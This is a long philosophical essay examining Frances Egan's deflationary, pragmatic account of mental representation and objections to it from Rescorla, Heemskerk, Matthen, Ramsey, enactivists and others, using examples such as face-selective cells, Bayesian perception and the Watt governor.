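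Suppose a cell fires four times in a tenth of a second on two occasions, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds on the first and at 10, 12, 14 and 90 milliseconds on the second. The firing rate is 40 spikes per second both times, so the vehicle is the same if it is the firing rate but different if it is the timing of the spikes.

Mace explains that neuroscientists find the same pattern again by coarse-graining, which means ignoring some of the differences between patterns. For example, they may average the activity of several cells or smooth a record of spikes. But the resulting pattern might not be one the brain uses, and researchers may even have created it by the way they processed their data. According to Mace, manipulating the brain doesn't show whether it uses the pattern, because present methods change too many things at once. She concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice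 but doesn't support realism about vehicles.

In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace gives the example of engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Some models locate them in molecules, others in the connections between neurons, and others in groups of neurons. She thinks the failure to settle such questions is a good reason to be a pragmatist about vehicles as well as contents.

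Egan can reply that uncertainty about vehicles differs from the indeterminacy of content. Mace describes the uncertainty about engrams as a limit on our knowledge. In the spike example, whether rate or timing matters depends partly on whether the cells that receive the spikes behave differently in the two cases, which better experiments could show. On Egan's view, no experiment could settle in the same way whether the frog's firing represents a fly. But her reply works only if the causal facts single out the vehicles. Almost any difference between two patterns will somehow affect other cells, so scientists also have to decide which effects matter to the capacity they are studying. Mace's problem therefore gives Egan a reason to be cautious about whether neuroscientists have found the real vehicles yet.

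An exchange in the comments under Mace's post about memory gives much less support to content. A reader asked what calling a pattern a representation adds if its causal role is enough to identify it. Mace answered that causal organization provides much of the real explanation, and that talk of representation lets researchers connect processes in the brain to things outside it. Egan says much the same about the gloss.

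### Bayesian models of perception

Psychologists also explain perception without saying much about neurons. Bayesian models treat perception as inference from uncertain evidence. Several different scenes could have produced the image on a person's retina. On these models, the visual system estimates which scene is the real one by combining how well each would account for the image with how likely it was beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining them. For a patch of surface that is either a bump or a dent, the theorem states:

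P(bump | image) = P(image | bump) × P(bump) / P(image)

The left-hand side is the probability that the patch is a bump, given the image. Suppose the patch looks bright at the top and dark at the bottom. A bump looks like this when the light comes from above, and a dent does when the light comes from below. If the light comes from above 80% of the time, the probability of this image is 0.8 for a bump and 0.2 for a dent. If bumps and dents are equally common, the probability that the patch is a bump is

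(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If only one patch in five is a bump, the probability that the patch is a bump falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. A model with these invented numbers would predict that people usually see such a patch as a bump, but become less sure when dents are more common.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that these models contradict Egan's account, because they classify perceptual states by what the states represent. They identify a state as an estimate of a particular shape in the world, and explain it by other states that are also classified by what they represent. In the example, the person sees a bump partly because their visual system assumes that light usually comes from above. Without the references to shapes and light, there seems to be no explanation left.

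Egan replies that Bayesian models do not yet posit vehicles. They specify the estimate that the system should reach, but not the internal structures and causal steps that produce it. Until someone describes these, she argues, the models are not committed to representations in the relevant sense, and we cannot tell whether content identifies the states or merely glosses them. For now, theorists can describe the states only by their presumed contents. Egan also cites researchers who are wary of reading the models literally, such as Wanja Wiese, who points out that a system can carry out Bayesian inference without representing the values of probabilities.

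This reply postpones the question, because Egan also holds that describing the function a system computes can be explanatory before anyone knows how the brain computes it. If Bayesian models already explain something, Rescorla can point out that they do so in terms of shapes and light.

Her other reply deals with this better. She says that the models, to the extent that they describe the brain at all, describe it as computing an approximation to Bayes' theorem, which is a function-theoretic characterization. The calculation above would still give 0.8 if we replaced "bump" and "dent" with "hypothesis 1" and "hypothesis 2", and a doctor could use it to choose between two diagnoses. Egan can appeal to the ecological component to connect the first hypothesis with bumps.

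Rescorla thinks the mathematical description is the dispensable part, because it depends on our units of measurement. Egan finds this puzzling and compares it to thinking that a device that adds must represent numbers in base 10. That comparison is not quite fair to Rescorla. Writing five as 101 in binary changes the numeral but not the number, whereas converting centimetres to inches changes the number. If a person's visual system estimates that a cup is 50 centimetres away, it also estimates that the cup is about 20 inches away. The two descriptions use different numbers, but nothing about the person has changed. Rescorla can say that what stays the same is an estimate of the cup's distance.

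Egan can answer, as she does about masses in grams and kilograms, that the calculation has the same structure in either unit, so a realist about the computation need not treat any particular numbers as special. But whether the state's relation to the cup's distance is only a gloss still depends on whether the ecological component can account for everything that the reference to distance explains.

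### Cells that respond to faces

Johan Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to meet Egan's challenge with a real experiment. Egan holds that content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists use it to classify the states they posit and a natural relation determines it. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them.

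Chang and Tsao marked landmarks such as the eyes and hairline by hand on images of 200 faces. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the combinations of features that accounted for most of the differences between the faces. They kept 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture and hue, so that 50 numbers could describe any face. They generated new faces by choosing these numbers at random and recorded how strongly single cells in macaque monkeys fired at each face.

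Chang and Tsao found that the cells' responses fitted a simple rule. Each cell multiplies the face's 50 numbers in pairs with 50 numbers of its own and adds up the results (a dot product). Cells in one region (ML/MF) responded mainly to shape, and cells in another (AM) mainly to appearance. They accurately reconstructed the faces the monkeys had seen, and concluded that about 200 cells were enough to decode any human face. These results counted against the idea that each cell represents a particular individual.

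In an example of the rule, each face has four numbers, the first two measuring shape and the last two appearance. The shape cell's own numbers are (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the appearance cell's are (0, 0, 1, 2).

| Face | Shape | Appearance | Shape cell's output | Appearance cell's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3, −1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| B, same shape as A | 2, 1 | 0, 4 | 2.5 | 8 |
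| C, same appearance as A | 4, 2 | 3, −1 | 5 | 1 |

Heemskerk argues that the scientists classify the cells by what they represent, which is shape or appearance. The function the cells compute cannot distinguish the two types, he says, because both compute the dot product. Their location does not distinguish them either, because Chang and Tsao found some cells of both types in both regions.

But "dot product" names an operation that takes two lists of numbers. Each cell has its own fixed second list, so it computes a narrower function from faces to outputs. The table shows that the two cells give different outputs for the same face, so they compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle determines a cell's own numbers, and that the numbers tell us little about face recognition unless we know which features of a face they correspond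 to. That is true, but it is also true of Egan's other examples, which is why she adds the ecological component. Heemskerk thinks the ecological component in this case contains only a correlation with faces, but Egan's definition allows it to include the more specific correlation with facial shape.

Heemskerk also argues that a change in content would change the system itself. Suppose all faces became flat and differed in the sounds they emitted instead of their shapes. If the cells now represented sound, the animal would either fail to recognise faces or have to do it differently. But the example requires the receptors that feed the cells to be sensitive to the sound, and later areas to be able to use the information. Those causal facts could explain the difference in behaviour by themselves. Egan's thought experiment about Visua and Twin Visua avoids this problem because the two mechanisms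 are physically identical and only their surroundings differ.

Heemskerk's stronger argument is that the brain, not the theorist's interests, limits what a cell represents, because a cell can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. He draws on Lee de-Wit and colleagues, who warned in 2016 that neuroscientists often study what an experimenter can read from brain activity instead of what the rest of the brain can read. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information experimenters could decode was related to participants' behaviour. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times per second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to later neurons that respond to any higher rate as they would to 50. An experimenter could use the first neuron to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not.

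Based on this, he proposes three principles for finding studies in which content does explanatory work:

1. The study includes a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode.
2. It describes the content in technical terms that are precise enough to test.
3. The representation serves a capacity that involves the outside world, such as recognising faces.

By the second principle, the cells in Chang and Tsao's study represent "shape" in the technical sense of a particular arrangement of landmarks. Saying that they represent faces is only a gloss, because "face" has no technical definition in the study.

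The decoding requirement rules out many candidates without relying on anyone's interests, but it doesn't solve the near-or-far problem. The monkeys saw computer-generated images. If later areas can decode the arrangement of landmarks on a face, they can equally be said to decode the arrangement of landmarks in the image. Heemskerk allows some indeterminacy when it makes no difference to which phenomenon the scientists have isolated. Here it does, because there was an image in front of the monkey but no face. The cell was accurate if it represented the image's shape and arguably mistaken if it represented the shape of a face. A realist could accept either answer, but the limits on what the brain can decode don't show which is right.

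### Images that fool classifiers

*Troubles with mathematical contents* uses an example from artificial networks, where engineers already know what kind of function the system computes. A deep classifier turns an image into probabilities for labels such as "cat" and "dog". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a classifier confidently give the wrong label. The same altered image often causes the same error in other classifiers, even ones with different structures and parameters. Facchin argues that the mathematical contents do not explain the errors, because they differ between networks that make the same mistake. The explanations he discusses appeal instead to features of images or to how things look, which he counts as cognitive content.

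In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation, though researchers still disagree about the details. They traced many of these errors to patterns that people do not notice and that small changes can disrupt, but that do help to predict the labels of ordinary images. Different networks learn from similar images, so they rely on similar patterns and make similar mistakes. This fits Egan's account better than Facchin suggests. A correlation between a pattern and a label is a fact about the network's normal environment, so it belongs in the ecological component. Different collections of photographs of cats and dogs can share the same patterns, so the errors can persist when engineers change the training images. Facchin takes this persistence as a reason to doubt that the ecological component can help. Networks with different parameters can also compute nearly the same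 function. We do need human labels to call the output a *mistake*, which is one of the jobs Egan gives to the gloss.

### Taking something to be a sphere

In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen argues that we need content to explain how people respond to what they see. He describes a picture that looks like a photograph of a sphere but could be a clever lighting effect. The visual system computes the same thing, which he calls C, in both cases. When people see something that produces C, they cup their hands to pick it up, and if it is on a slope they expect it to roll. Egan would say that computing C helps people because the things that produce it are often spheres. Matthen thinks that scientists may also want to say that people *take* such things to be spheres, because this explains what people do as well as why it usually works. He adds that if children develop these responses even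 in places where natural spheres are rare or look different, the link between C and spheres is built into the visual system, not added by theorists.

He also compares the two kinds of content to two kinds of explanation in biology. Biologists need to explain both how birds navigate when they migrate and why migrating helped them survive. Similarly, the mathematical description explains how we identify spheres visually, and the usefulness of detecting spheres explains why we compute C.

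In *No Explanation without Representation* (2013), his response to Egan, Matthen objects that no description of human motor control could be neutral about the environment. He adds that the system depends on evolutionary history, including which organs were available to be adapted for the task. Egan answers this second point that computational theories do not have to explain why a species has a particular system. Biologists can ask why some animals have compound eyes, or why some have four types of colour receptor, and the answers probably do not depend on what anything represents. The same could be true of the sphere detector, which may have evolved because C usually occurred when there was a sphere to grasp.

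Egan suspects that she and Matthen disagree most deeply about conscious experience. Matthen thinks it is obvious that things seem a certain way to people, and supports a proposal to give unconscious states whatever contents would connect them with how things seem. Egan does not deny that experience is representational. But she says that computational scientists do not assign contents this way, and that conscious experience can have content even if the unconscious states that produce it do not have content essentially.

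Her answer works well for the cupped hand. C can cause the motor system to cup the hand, which usually works because C usually occurs when there is a sphere. If the apparent sphere is a lighting effect, the hand makes the same movement and fails to pick anything up. We can explain both outcomes without saying that C represents a sphere.

The expectation that the object will roll is harder to explain in this way. As Matthen points out, people learn that spheres roll, not that things producing C roll, and they can check whether something is a sphere without looking at it. Someone who discovers by touch that the object is flat will stop expecting it to roll, even though it looks the same. The natural explanation is that the person knows that spheres roll and no longer believes the object is a sphere. This explanation relies on the contents of beliefs and on how they fit together. Egan's theories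 of edge detection and reaching do not include beliefs, so they cannot show that an explanation in terms of computations and correlations alone could replace this one.

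## Whether the account explains aboutness or explains it away

Suppose Egan is right that scientists can explain seeing and reaching without saying that any internal state represents an edge or a cup. A critic can then argue that she has not explained aboutness but removed it from the mind. The argument has four premises:

1. The theory proper contains only the function a mechanism computes, an account of how it computes it, and facts about the environment, such as what the mechanism's states normally covary with.
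2. Neither computing a function nor covarying with something makes a state be about anything in the world.
3. Egan adds only an intentional gloss, a description that theorists give for their own purposes.
4. A description of this kind cannot make a state really be about something.

The critic concludes that no state of the mind is really about anything.

Egan accepts the first three premises. She cannot use mathematical content to reject the first, because a brain state with the vector (20, 15) as its content would be about a vector, not a cup. She would add to the third premise that a gloss must fit what a state tracks and how the system uses it.

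Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what "really" means. If a state is really about something only when nobody's interpretation is needed, the premise is trivially true. Egan then has to accept the conclusion, because she holds that mental states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss". But if "really" means only that the facts justify the description, she can reject the premise. A stone has a mass of 7 only relative to a unit such as grams, but it still has mass. The critic can reply that the stone's mass is there to be measured, and ask what the gloss measures in the brain. Egan answers that we use content to describe real features of the mind that are not themselves intentional.

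### Ramsey's five conditions

William Ramsey, the critic of representational theories, made the charge more precise in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. In her chapter on the deflationary account, Egan lists five conditions that he places on a theory of mental representation:

1. Mental representations should do a job sufficiently like that of clear cases, such as sentences and maps.
2. Their content should be causally relevant to what they do in cognitive processes.
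3. The theory should not count many things as representations that clearly are not.
4. It should not presuppose abilities such as understanding, which would leave representation underexplained.
5. It should not "overexplain" representation by explaining it away.

Egan thinks her account satisfies the first, third and fourth conditions. She rejects the second as it stands and challenges the fifth.

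The fourth is the easiest for Egan to answer. A brain that stores information also needs processes that can use it. If those processes had to understand that information, the theory would assume what it was meant to explain. Egan's vehicles affect one another only through properties unrelated to meaning, as the voltages in an adder do, so her theory does not require anything in the brain to understand them.

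On the first condition, Egan doubts that utterances, maps, photographs and graphs all do the same job. People often say that a representation "stands in" for what it represents, and she replies that this is vague enough to cover a brain state too, once a gloss has assigned it a content. The frog's firing, for example, stands in for the fly in the process that leads to the tongue strike. But a map stands in for a town because people consult it instead of walking around the town, and nobody consults the frog's cell. Maps also have only derived intentionality, so showing that a brain state is like a map is not enough to answer a critic looking for original intentionality.

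### Does content cause anything?

Many philosophers share Ramsey's second condition. Dretske, for example, wanted an account of content "getting its hands on the wheel". Egan points out that content is abstract and so cannot literally cause anything. She therefore considers a more careful claim, that a state's having a certain content causally explains the role it plays. She rejects this too, because she thinks the causal role comes first. When a cell in the frog fires, it triggers the strike through its connections to other cells. A theorist then chooses the content "fly" or "frog food" to pick out a part of this causal process that matters for some explanation. The content seems to explain the causal role because the theorist chose it to fit that role, but in Egan's view it does not causally explain anything.

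This works if content is what Egan says it is, but Dretske understood content differently. Suppose a rat repeatedly finds food by turning left when a certain place cell fires, and its brain changes so that the firing now makes it turn left. The firing acquired this effect because it used to occur at a place where turning left led to food. On Dretske's account, what a state indicated during learning can therefore help explain what it does now.

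Egan can accept this explanation, because it involves only a correlation and a learning process. She would deny that the correlation is content, since the firing also correlated with the landmarks around the rat. Shea would answer that only the rat's location explains why turning left led to food. Ramsey's second condition therefore doesn't independently test Egan's account. Whether content is causally relevant depends on whether the relations that shaped the state's role can determine a content, and Egan and the tracking theorists already disagree about that.

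### The Watt governor

The third condition is harder to apply than it sounds. Philosophers often test it on the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The governor's arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. The arms then drop, and the valve opens again.

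Since Tim van Gelder brought the centrifugal governor into debates about the mind in 1995, philosophers have disagreed about whether the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. Egan lists Bechtel and Anthony Chemero among those who think it makes sense to say that it does, and Ramsey and Lawrence Shapiro among those who do not.

The case is hard because the governor has much of what tracking theorists require. The arms' angle covaries with the engine's speed, the valve's response to the angle helps to control the speed, and engineers designed the device to work this way. Error even seems possible. If the arms jam at the angle for normal speed while the engine races, the valve stays open when it should close. Yet few people would say that a steam engine's states are about things in the way thoughts are.

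Ramsey's own proposal has a similar problem. He describes a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder moving along a groove steers its wheels. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation because it has the same structure as the tunnel. François Tonneau objected that, by this standard, a key represents a lock.

Egan thinks such cases reveal little about the mind and that our intuitions about them settle nothing. She asks the narrower question of when a theory of a cognitive capacity, such as seeing or grasping, posits representations. She answers that it does so when it identifies vehicles that play a causal role in the capacity and a gloss assigns them contents. This answer has no implications for steam engines. She grants that it falls short of a general metaphysical account of representation, and suspects there may be no interesting one to find.

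This project differs from the familiar one of looking for necessary and sufficient conditions by analysing concepts, which Buchanan and Grzankowski describe in *Why Bother With Mental Representations?* with reference to a 1992 paper by Stephen Stich. If an animal controlled its swimming speed with an organ built exactly like a steam engine's governor, a biologist's theory of how it swims could identify the organ's position as a vehicle and describe it as representing speed. On Egan's account, that theory would posit a representation but an engineer's theory of the steam engine would not, which is odd because the organ and the governor work in the same way.

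Egan can accept this because her account concerns what theories posit. But the critic wanted to know whether the animal's organ is about anything, and the difference between the biologist's and the engineer's interests does not help answer that. Egan satisfies Ramsey's third condition only because she does not offer the kind of theory he had in mind.

### The comparison with life

Ramsey's fifth condition restates the critic's argument. Ramsey holds that if a theory's representations are "mere causal relays", which only pass on an effect as a falling domino does, then the theory no longer involves representation. He thinks this is true of connectionist models, which explain cognition by the spread of activity through networks of simple units.

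Egan says that a representation differs from a relay because an interpretation function assigns contents to the representation. A pattern of activity in a network can therefore count as a representation if it helps to produce the capacity and has a content in the gloss. But the network would work the same way without the gloss. Egan acknowledges that, because the contents are only in the gloss, someone might say that representation has disappeared, but she questions whether a good theory has to avoid this.

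Egan argues that a reductive explanation, especially of something mental, will often look like explaining away. Biochemists explain life in terms of processes involving carbon-based molecules, which leaves no place for the *élan vital*, the special force that was once supposed to make things alive. Egan doesn't think this is a fault in biochemistry. Similarly, if scientists really explain our capacity to represent things, the words "representation" and "content" must at some point drop out of the explanation, and what remains may look like causal relays.

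The comparison supports part of Egan's position. A theory that used the notion of representation at every level would not have reduced it to anything, so the absence of the word from the theory proper is no objection to her account. Fodor and Field have to accept this, since both insisted that aboutness must be something else underneath.

Biochemists got rid of the vital force, but they explained life without getting rid of it. Bacteria are still alive, and they were alive before there were any biologists. If aboutness is like life, a successful reduction should specify which states are about what, whether or not anyone describes them. Egan's account does not do this, because the facts in her theory proper are compatible with several contents. If aboutness is instead like the vital force, we should conclude that it does not exist, which Egan does not want to do.

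Egan could reply that life is less independent of our interests than it seems. In a note to her 2014 paper, she writes that, from the perspective of fundamental physics, the line between living and non-living matter is no less arbitrary than the line between a rational process and a mistake. Viruses show that the boundary of life is unclear, but a frog is clearly alive. The choice between "fly" and "food", however, affects even an ordinary case, because it determines whether a frog that snaps at a beetle has made a mistake.

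Explanations of aboutness also lack the wide acceptance that explanations of life have won. Aizawa (2025) notes in a call for papers, *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, that forty years of attempts to explain how content arises from things without content have produced no widely accepted theory.

Egan thinks Ramsey's condition gets something right. People know their own thoughts and feelings at first hand, so a theory stated only in terms of causes and computations leaves a gap between what it describes and what they wanted explained. The theorist has to bridge that gap, and the gloss is meant to do so. She expects a reductive explanation of conscious experience would need a gloss too.

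She also argues that a successful tracking theory would leave a similar gap, because many things without minds might meet its conditions. Some philosophers hold that plants' internal clocks represent time, for example, though plants are not thought to have the kind of intentionality that minds have. A tracking theory might then show that thoughts are nothing special. This is a fair warning to realists, but they would lose less than Egan does, because if a tracking theory were true, there would still be a fact about what each thought represents, even though thoughts would share their aboutness with plants.

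### Reconstructing intentionality

Egan's proposal for closing the gap has developed over time. In 2014, she argued that computational theories should not posit intrinsic intentionality, and her claims for them were modest. She wrote that a well-confirmed theory that also described its neural realization would make "some progress" towards a reductive explanation. In *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2021), she similarly held that cognitive science can give the study of mental states a naturalistic foundation only if it makes no essential reference to meaning, content or processes such as understanding.

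Egan's 2025 book goes further and offers a "reconstruction of intentionality". In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, Egan says that computational psychology and neuroscience characterize a sense in which a person's activity is "directed at relevant aspects of the world". On her view, this directedness is causal and "is not an intentional relation", and it has neither determinate content nor correctness conditions. Adding a suitable gloss to the account of these causal processes yields, she says, "full-blooded representation", which has both.

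Reaching for a cup shows how the two parts fit together. If someone moves the cup during the reach, the brain recomputes the difference vector and the hand changes course. The reach is directed at the cup in the sense that the cup's position controls where the hand goes. If the cup stands in water and the hand misses, as it did with the coin, the theory proper explains the miss without counting any brain state as false. Once a theorist adds that a particular state represents the cup's position, that state is inaccurate.

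Genuine intentionality was supposed to have determinate content, allow for error and be independent of interpreters. Some philosophers add that its content must be essential. The table compares directedness alone with directedness plus a gloss on these four marks.

| Mark | Directedness alone | Directedness with a gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate content | No, it has no content | Yes, the content that the gloss assigns |
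| Possibility of error | No, it has no correctness conditions | Yes, relative to the gloss |
| Independence from interpreters | Yes, but there is no content to be independent | No |
| Essential content | No | No, because a different gloss could suit the same kind of state |

The last row would not trouble Egan or many realists, since content can be genuine without being essential. The first three rows matter more. With the gloss, a state has determinate content and can be wrong, but only because someone has interpreted it. Without the gloss, its directedness does not depend on interpreters, but it has no content that could be right or wrong. Neither column has all three marks, and combining the columns does not help, because the first two marks still depend on an interpreter.

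If a reconstruction has to have the features of what it reconstructs, the deflationary account falls short. It does better at explaining why we attribute aboutness to people and animals. They really do adjust their behaviour to particular things around them, usually successfully, and describing them as right or wrong about those things helps us keep track of when they succeed and fail. A fuel gauge's content also depends on interpreters, but the gauge doesn't act on what it registers, so directedness does capture one difference between minds and gauges.

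### A fourth way with the hard problem

Egan thinks Hutto and Myin's hard problem of content leaves theorists three options: give up content, explain it naturalistically in some other way, or accept it as primitive, which she considers a kind of dualism. Her own fourth option is to keep content, recognize that it depends partly on pragmatic considerations, and confine it to the gloss. Since the theory proper then contains no content about the world to explain, the hard problem does not arise for it.

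The enactivists Myin and Hutto (2020), in *Deflating Deflationism about Mental Representation*, argue that deflationism undercuts the main reason for positing mental representations. Theorists posited them because their contents were supposed to help explain what organisms do. If talk of representations is just a convenient way of labelling states, and commits nobody to the claim that content helps explain what organisms do, that reason disappears. Myin and Hutto conclude that if the arguments for deflationism are good, they support the enactivist view that some forms of cognition have no content.

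Enactivists are right that Egan's position is close to theirs. She says herself that, without an interpretation, the states in her theory would be mere causal relays. That leaves her with the vehicles, and an enactivist may ask why anyone should call them *representational* vehicles.

Egan has two replies. The first is that the vehicles explain behaviour through the computations they take part in, and they explain it equally well if we stop calling them representations. An enactivist who wants to explain seeing without internal computation therefore still disagrees with her about how seeing works. She can also say that the gloss has a non-causal role, which is to show that a theory full of vectors and filters is a theory of seeing and reaching. The first reply is better, but it defends computation, not representation. The second justifies using the word "representation", but someone who denied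 that the frog's firing has any content of its own could use the word for the same purpose. Egan and the enactivists largely agree about what content brain states have when nobody is describing them.

Hutto and Myin differ from Egan more over human thought. They hold that people who have mastered language have thoughts that are true or false in the full sense. Egan extends her pragmatism about content to those thoughts, so her view is more radical in this respect.

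### Beliefs, experiences and reasons

The critic concluded that *no* mental state is really about anything, so it matters how Egan treats beliefs. She compares attributing a belief to taking a measurement. As Orlandi explains, a thermometer reading of 20 °C places an object's temperature on a numerical scale without implying that the temperature is made of numbers. Similarly, for Egan, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a "causal complex" in that person. This does not imply that the belief has the structure of a sentence, or that the person stands in a substantive relation to something that means it is raining.

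Orlandi asks why "believes it is raining" should pick out the right causal complex. It would be strange if the phrase picked out whatever makes a person laugh uncontrollably instead of whatever makes the person look for an umbrella. The realist can answer that the person has an internal representation of the fact that it is raining. Egan can answer that the state normally occurs when it is raining and leads to behaviour that suits rain, so the sentence about rain is the natural one to use. This explains why the attribution works in simple cases. It would need more detail to handle Orlandi's other example, the difference between believing it is raining and hoping it is, since someone can hope for rain during a drought.

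Egan takes a similar approach to perception. On the view she calls external sortalism, having an experience of something red is having the kind of experience that typically occurs when one faces something red. She borrows this from J. J. C. Smart's 1959 treatment of afterimages, in which a person seems to see red although nothing red is present either outside or in the brain. Orlandi objects that the view leaves open what such an experience consists in, so a philosopher who thinks the experience consists in representing something red could also accept the view. If so, the view does not show that experiences lack contents of their own.

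Chirimuuta objects to drawing conclusions about the mind in general from science. She holds that aboutness belongs with giving and assessing reasons, not with causes. Science explains things by their causes, she argues, so its theories would include only causal relations even if there were others. It is therefore "not a discovery of science" that relations are causal and not intentional, just as a survey that recorded only people's heights would not show that they had no names. She takes Egan's remark that the notion of content will eventually drop out of naturalistic explanations as a sign that Egan, if forced to choose, would keep the scientific picture of people over the everyday one.

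In her reply, Egan says that "we don't have to choose". She rejects two ideas that she thinks philosophers have wrongly added to the everyday picture. One is that a theory of our cognitive capacities has to describe them in intentional terms throughout. The other is that everyday talk of beliefs is an early version of Fodor's theory, on which believing something is being related to a sentence inside the head. She thinks that in everyday psychology we appeal to beliefs both to predict what people do and to judge whether it is rational. In her view, being judged in this way leads people to behave more rationally, which makes them easier to predict.

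This reply shows that Egan does not want to abolish talk of beliefs, but it does not answer Chirimuuta's point that science could not have found intentional relations even if they existed. A better defence is that Egan never relied only on the absence of these relations from science. She also argued that the natural relations philosophers have proposed fail to fix a single content, which is a reason to doubt theories that build content out of those relations. But Chirimuuta can accept that result, since she doubts that anyone could build content out of natural relations. For her, it shows that aboutness belongs to a different way of understanding people.

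Chirimuuta's position also has a drawback. If aboutness belongs with giving and assessing reasons, it applies easily to a person who mistakes a shadow for a step and then admits the mistake, but a frog never gives reasons for anything. So her objection defends the aboutness of human thought but leaves Egan's account of the frog's cell largely intact. Egan explains how everyday psychology holds people to standards of rationality without saying that their beliefs have contents of their own. This leaves open whether people could interpret one another, or hold anyone to a standard, if their own thoughts weren't already about something.

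## Whether the interpreter's own thoughts must already be about something

A physiologist who describes a frog's cell as representing a fly must be thinking about the cell and about flies. On the deflationary account, the cell's content depends on that description. If the same goes for the physiologist, then the physiologist's thought has content only because of some further description, and it is unclear where this ends. We can set out the objection as a regress:

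1. A state of a mind or brain has content only relative to a gloss.
2. Anyone who gives a gloss has a thought with content, such as the thought that this cell fires at flies.
3. By the first premise, that thought has content only relative to another gloss, and whoever gives that one must also have a thought with content.
4. So either the series of glosses never ends, or it runs in a circle, or some thoughts have content that doesn't depend on a gloss.

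Suppose a psychologist interprets the physiologist, and a historian of science interprets the psychologist. The number of people is finite, so the series can't go on forever. If the physiologist then interprets the historian, each person's thoughts depend on the next person's for their content, and nothing seems to give any of them content in the first place. The critic concludes that some thoughts have original intentionality. Egan can't easily reject the first premise, since she asserts it of mental and neural states alike.

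### Aims are about things too

Neander raised the objection against Egan in 2015, calling it "a whopping big worry". Her version concerns the aims that are supposed to make one content more appropriate than another. An aim to explain how human vision works differs in content from an aim to explain how geese fly. A content pragmatist therefore uses the content of people's aims to account for ascriptions of content, while denying that mental content is real. Neander thinks this "looks a lot like dualism", because it leaves the content of the aims basic and unexplained.

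Neander points out that an ecologist can refer to a toad's prey as prey even if the toad doesn't represent it that way, because the ecologist, not the toad, needs the concept of prey. She uses this to argue that only explanations of the toad's own capacities bear on what it represents. But it also means that a gloss in terms of prey relies on a concept that the interpreter, here the ecologist, already has.

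Fictionalists face a similar difficulty. Mark Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) argues that treating neural representations as fictions does not avoid the problem of naturalising representation. One reason to expect this is that a fiction needs people who make it up or go along with it, and pretending that a cell represents a fly is itself a state with content. Dennett's interpretivism raises the same question, since someone who predicts what a chess computer will do by treating it as rational has beliefs about the computer.

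### Limiting the account to brain states

The simplest reply is that the account was not meant to cover the physiologist's thoughts. In the discussion of her 2015 paper, Neander took Egan to be defending a theory of the contents that cognitive scientists ascribe, not a theory of people's thoughts. Coelho Mollo's *Content Pragmatism Defended* (2017) develops this reply by distinguishing the "representational content" of states such as the firing of a frog's cell from the "intentional content" of beliefs and other states of whole persons. The cell's content depends on a scientist's aims, but those aims have intentional content, so the regress stops after one step.

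Neander answers that the pragmatist must then explain "the real thing", the aboutness of people's thoughts. Coelho Mollo grants that this worry is fair, and that his reply reverses the usual strategy of explaining simple states first and building up to beliefs. But he argues that the content of people's thoughts is a different kind of content, which plausibly needs a different theory, and that the pragmatist need not be a realist about it. He suggests Dennett's intentional stance, or Robert Matthews's view that describing a belief is like taking a measurement. He accepts that the prospects of content pragmatism then depend partly on such theories.

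This reply shows that the view is coherent, but it may only postpone the regress. If people have beliefs only insofar as someone could usefully interpret them as having beliefs, then their beliefs also depend on an interpreter. The reply succeeds only if the theory of people's beliefs does not rely on interpreters whose thoughts already have content.

Egan can no longer limit her account in this way, because the second half of her 2025 book applies it to everyday beliefs and perception.

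### Purposes that nobody has

A deflationist could instead say that content is relative to purposes without requiring anyone to have them. A stone has a mass of 7 relative to grams even if nobody ever weighs it. Similarly, "small dark moving thing" might be the best content for the cell's firing, relative to the purpose of explaining how a frog catches prey, even if no scientist had ever studied frogs. This account avoids the regress because it doesn't require an interpreter.

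However, this makes content look more real than a deflationist wants. Neander imagines two methods of explanation that are equally good in the long run, one supporting content C and the other content Q. She asks why we shouldn't conclude that the state really has content C relative to one method and content Q relative to the other. A naturalist could accept that. When a commenter asked her about such a pluralist view, Neander conceded that it might survive her arguments. Pluralists could also explain the researchers' own thoughts differently from each perspective, so they would have several explanations of aboutness instead of none.

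Coelho Mollo separates pragmatism from realism by claiming, on the pragmatist's behalf, that there is no fact about what a state represents apart from people's practices of ascribing content. But the people who ascribe content have aims and thoughts, whose content would also depend on ascription, so the regress returns. The deflationist can avoid the regress by making content depend on possible purposes, but then some facts about content hold whether or not anyone interprets anything. Making content depend on the purposes of actual interpreters keeps the view distinct from realism, but the deflationist must then explain how those purposes get their content.

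### Beliefs and temperatures

Egan's account of belief suggests a way to reject the second premise. Many philosophers think that to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. *Numbers and Propositions* calls this the Relational Thesis and points out a causal problem with it. Propositions are abstract objects with no location in space or time, so it is hard to see how being related to one could make a person pick up an umbrella.

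Egan's comparison of beliefs with temperatures removes this problem, because the clause "that it is raining" then specifies a state of the believer without being something the believer is related to. It also limits what we can infer from the clause.

| Cup | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 68 |
| C | 30 | 86 |

In Celsius, the number for cup B is twice the number for cup A, but in Fahrenheit it isn't, so the doubling isn't a fact about the water. On both scales, C is the warmest and B is halfway between A and C, and these are facts about the water. The numbers don't cause anything. If we pour cup C over an ice cube, the heat of the water melts the ice, not the number 30.

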